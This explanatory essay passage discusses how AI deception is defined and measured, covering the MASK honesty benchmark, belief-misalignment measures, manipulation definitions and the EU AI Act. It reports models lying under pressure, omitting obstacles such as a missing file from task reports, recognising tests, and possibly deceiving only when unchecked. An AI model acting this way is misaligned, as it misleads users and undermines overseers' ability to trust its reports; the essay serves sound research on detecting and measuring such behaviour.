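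A model may mislead someone without doing so for the effect on that person's beliefs. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may simply have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, that suggests it is not trying to influence what he thinks. They call this kind of behaviour *conditioned* deception, as opposed to *tactical* deception, such as a bluff in poker, where the agent acts because of the effect on someone else's mind. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog.

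### Measuring honesty separately from accuracy

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, reduce the problem of identifying beliefs by asking mostly about matters of fact that a model is likely to have a settled answer to. The procedure has three steps:

1. Ask the model about the fact several times in a neutral way. If its answers agree, they count as its belief, B. If they don't, it has no belief.
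2. Put the model in a situation where it has a reason to say something false, such as writing a press statement for a client, and record its statement, S.
3. Use another language model to extract what S and B claim, and compare them. If they differ, the model has lied. If B is false, it is inaccurate.

A model that sincerely repeats a mistake is therefore honest but inaccurate.

Ren and colleagues define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that someone believe it. They do not test for this intent, but they chose situations in which the model's words could plausibly deceive somebody and left out obvious fiction, such as a request to say that the Moon is made of cheese. Their measure is close to BIC's definition of lying without the intention clause, and their choice of examples excludes jokes.

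"The MASK Benchmark" tested 30 models on 1,500 examples. Among ten well-known models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often (26.6 per cent of the time) and Grok 2 most often (63 per cent). In a set of 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Using accuracy as a measure of honesty would have led us to conclude that they were more honest.

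Some later models score much higher, but the range is still wide. Scores on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, run from about 42 to 96 per cent. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of results from Anthropic, gives 95.4 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives around 45 per cent for Code World Model and 88.3 per cent for gpt-oss-120b. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes another study using this method, which also found that greater capability did not guarantee honesty.

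Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false when it judged that the falsehoods would do little harm. BIC's definition of lying also requires the intent that someone believe the assertion, and a MASK score cannot show whether the model had that intent.

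A high score may also overstate a model's honesty. Scale Labs count every response that is not a lie towards the honesty score, including the roughly 25 to 35 per cent in which the model is evasive or has no clear belief. A model that evaded every question would therefore score 100 per cent. Models may also recognise the examples as tests. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who was most likely to have written MASK's prompts, it often answered that an AI researcher had.

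### Measuring what the listener ends up believing

MASK compares a model's statement with its belief, so it ignores the effect on the hearer. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured that effect in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*. They paired language models in conversations where one tried to influence the other, playing a seller inviting a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advising a patient, a charity worker asking for a donation, or two negotiators dividing items. Between them, twenty people rated 60 conversations for deceptiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers compared these ratings with five automatic measures, in which other language models judged the messages or estimated what the listener believed.

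| Measure | What it records | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Deception count | Share of messages judged deceptive | 0.672 |
| Deception rating | Average deceptiveness of the messages, from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |
| Falsehood count | Share of messages containing false information | 0.609 |
| Deceptive regret | How far the listener's beliefs moved in any direction | 0.738 |
| Belief misalignment | How much further from the truth the listener's beliefs ended up | 0.788 |

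Belief misalignment had the highest correlation with the human ratings, but with only 60 conversations, its lead over deceptive regret could be due to chance. None of the five measures depends directly on what the speaker was trying to do, so the study did not test whether a measure of intent would have matched the ratings better.

Which of two tasks looks more deceptive can depend on the measure used. Of the four tasks, dividing the items had the highest deception count (0.395) but the lowest belief misalignment (0.362), while asking for a donation had a deception count of only 0.170 but the highest belief misalignment (0.512). Abdulhai and colleagues report that models deceived in about 26 per cent of their turns without instructions to do so. That figure matches the average deception count, so it measures how often a judge found a message deceptive, not how far listeners' beliefs were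 from the truth.

Belief misalignment can also give a good score to a seller who tells a damaging lie. The formula is:

(listener's error at the end − listener's error at the start) / number of messages

Suppose a buyer wants to know five things about a house, such as whether it has a garage and whether the roof leaks. He starts by giving each a probability of 0.5, so his total error is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. In four messages, the seller convinces him of the truth about four of them and of a falsehood about the roof. His error is now 1. The measure is the change in error divided by the number of messages, or (1 − 2.5)/4 = −0.375. The score is negative because the seller has brought him closer to the truth overall, even if he buys the house because of the lie. Weighting the features by their importance to the buyer would help. The scoring rules of Fallis and Lewis have a similar weakness, since they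 can rate a firefly's beliefs as more accurate when it is about to die.

A practical advantage of a measure based on effects is that developers can use it in training. Abdulhai and colleagues trained a small model to talk about houses and penalized it for belief misalignment. Its average misalignment was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for a standard version of the model, but its average task success was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53.

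### The missing file

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that these models had more often failed than GPT-6 Astra, in two of its tests, to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Imagine that a user asks a model to summarise three quarterly reports. One file is missing, so the model summarises the other two without mentioning the problem. The user assumes that the summary covers all three. Each kind of definition asks something different about this omission:

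| Definition or measure | When the omission counts as deceptive |
|---|---|
| MASK | Never, because the benchmark leaves out omissions |
| Belief misalignment | When the user ends up further from the truth |
| Chen and colleagues | When the user's mistake differs from what the model believes, and his response could benefit the model |
| The 2021 logic of Bonnet and colleagues | When the model knows that its report will leave the user with the mistake and that he might otherwise have avoided it, and believes that it is a mistake |
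| BIC's withholding | When the model knows about the missing file and intends the user not to learn of it |

Even the measure based only on effects may miss this case. If the user was already certain that he would get a complete summary, the model's silence about the file did not move him further from the truth. The traditional account of deception handles this case better if we amend it to include sustaining a false belief. We would measure that effect by comparing the user's belief with the one he would have had if the model had mentioned the file.

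To be deceptive under the definition based on knowledge, the model must still be using the information from the error message about the file when it writes its report. It may no longer be doing so if it has produced thousands of words since the message appeared. The model must also expect the user to assume that the summary is complete. If the user is likely to notice that a quarter is missing, the model does not know that its report will mislead him, so under the 2021 logic it is not deceiving him.

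Researchers could look for intent by varying what the user knows, as Shkolnikov did with Amy. Every version should contain the same error message, but in some the user should already know about the missing file. An honest assistant has more reason to mention the file when the user doesn't know. If the model mentions it less often in that case, it may be trying to hide the problem. If the user's knowledge makes no difference, an oversight or a habit of writing tidy reports is a better explanation.

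OpenAI found that adding instructions to its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduced these omissions. We would expect this if the models had not treated obstacles as worth mentioning. But it does not rule out concealment, because someone who would hide a problem if nobody asked may admit it when told to report all problems. The instructions are useful to the user in either case, but what OpenAI can expect next depends on the cause. Instructions that correct an oversight will probably work on similar tasks, whereas a model that is trying to look successful might hide its failures in ways the instructions do not cover.

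### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Deception requires a false belief, but people can also be manipulated by flattery, pressure or an appeal to their fears. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, find that definitions of manipulation depend on four features:

- **Incentives:** whether the system would score better in training by changing people.
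- **Intent:** whether it behaves as though it were trying to change them.
- **Covertness:** whether the people affected are unaware of the influence or how it works.
- **Harm:** whether the influence leaves them worse off.

"Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems" proposes that a system is manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. The definition does not require harm, so a system could manipulate people for their own good.

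A system can have an incentive to influence people without intending to. If developers train a chatbot on users' ratings, it has an incentive to flatter them, but it may not have learned to do so, or it may have picked up a flattering style from human writing before anyone rated it. Considering covertness helps classify the prosecutor's case, which payoffs left unclear. He meant to influence the judge but did so openly, so he did not manipulate her under this definition.

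Jones and Bergen define manipulation as persuading someone covertly by exploiting weaknesses in how they make decisions, and they treat deception as one kind of manipulation. They count hallucinations as deception, so by their definitions a model that accidentally invents a reference manipulates the reader who believes it. They accept that this use of "deception" is broader than the ordinary one, but they adopt it because researchers often cannot tell whether a model's misleading behaviour is strategic, and because accidental falsehoods can do damage too.

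### What the EU rule requires

The ban in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", with "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group. The technique must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. People sometimes summarise the article more broadly, as a ban on techniques that have either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour.

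The EU AI Act covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour, so a regulator need not prove that anyone set out to distort it. An explanatory recital adds that the company need not have intended the harm. But the Act still applies the word "purposefully" to manipulative and deceptive techniques. If a chatbot learned to flatter people because its developers rewarded high ratings, it is not obvious whose purpose would count. The developers may not have wanted flattery, and definitions based on effects were meant to avoid the question of whether a chatbot has purposes.

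Regulators have good reasons to concentrate on effects. A customer who loses his savings because a chatbot misled him is harmed just as much if the chatbot had no intentions. Regulators can also measure what users believe and decide more easily than they can establish a model's aims. If the law required proof of intent, companies would have a reason not to investigate why their systems mislead people. Park and colleagues similarly argue that philosophical disputes about beliefs and goals should not delay action against AI deception.

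Rules based on effects need limits so that they do not penalise honest speakers. The Act's conditions about informed decisions and significant harm provide some of these limits. They would probably exclude the teacher's lesson on plants without anyone asking what she intended. But a regulator would have to work out what people would have decided without the technique, which may require an experiment.

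Blame depends more on intent than compensation does. A developer who trains a chatbot to frighten elderly customers into buying insurance deserves more blame than one whose chatbot does this because of an error that careful testing missed, even though the customers may suffer the same losses and both developers may owe them compensation. The relevant intent is the developers', and we can investigate it through their emails and design documents without deciding whether the chatbot has intentions of its own.

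Intent, or something that plays the same role in a machine, also matters for predicting what a model will do. If a model flatters everyone out of habit, developers can measure the flattery and train the model to stop. If it misleads people in order to make them believe something false, it may behave well whenever it expects someone to check, so it could pass every test based on effects and still deceive people later. Smith and colleagues therefore want detectors that identify tactical deception from something other than a model's behaviour. To test such a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as tactical deception, which Smith and colleagues argue are not yet available.
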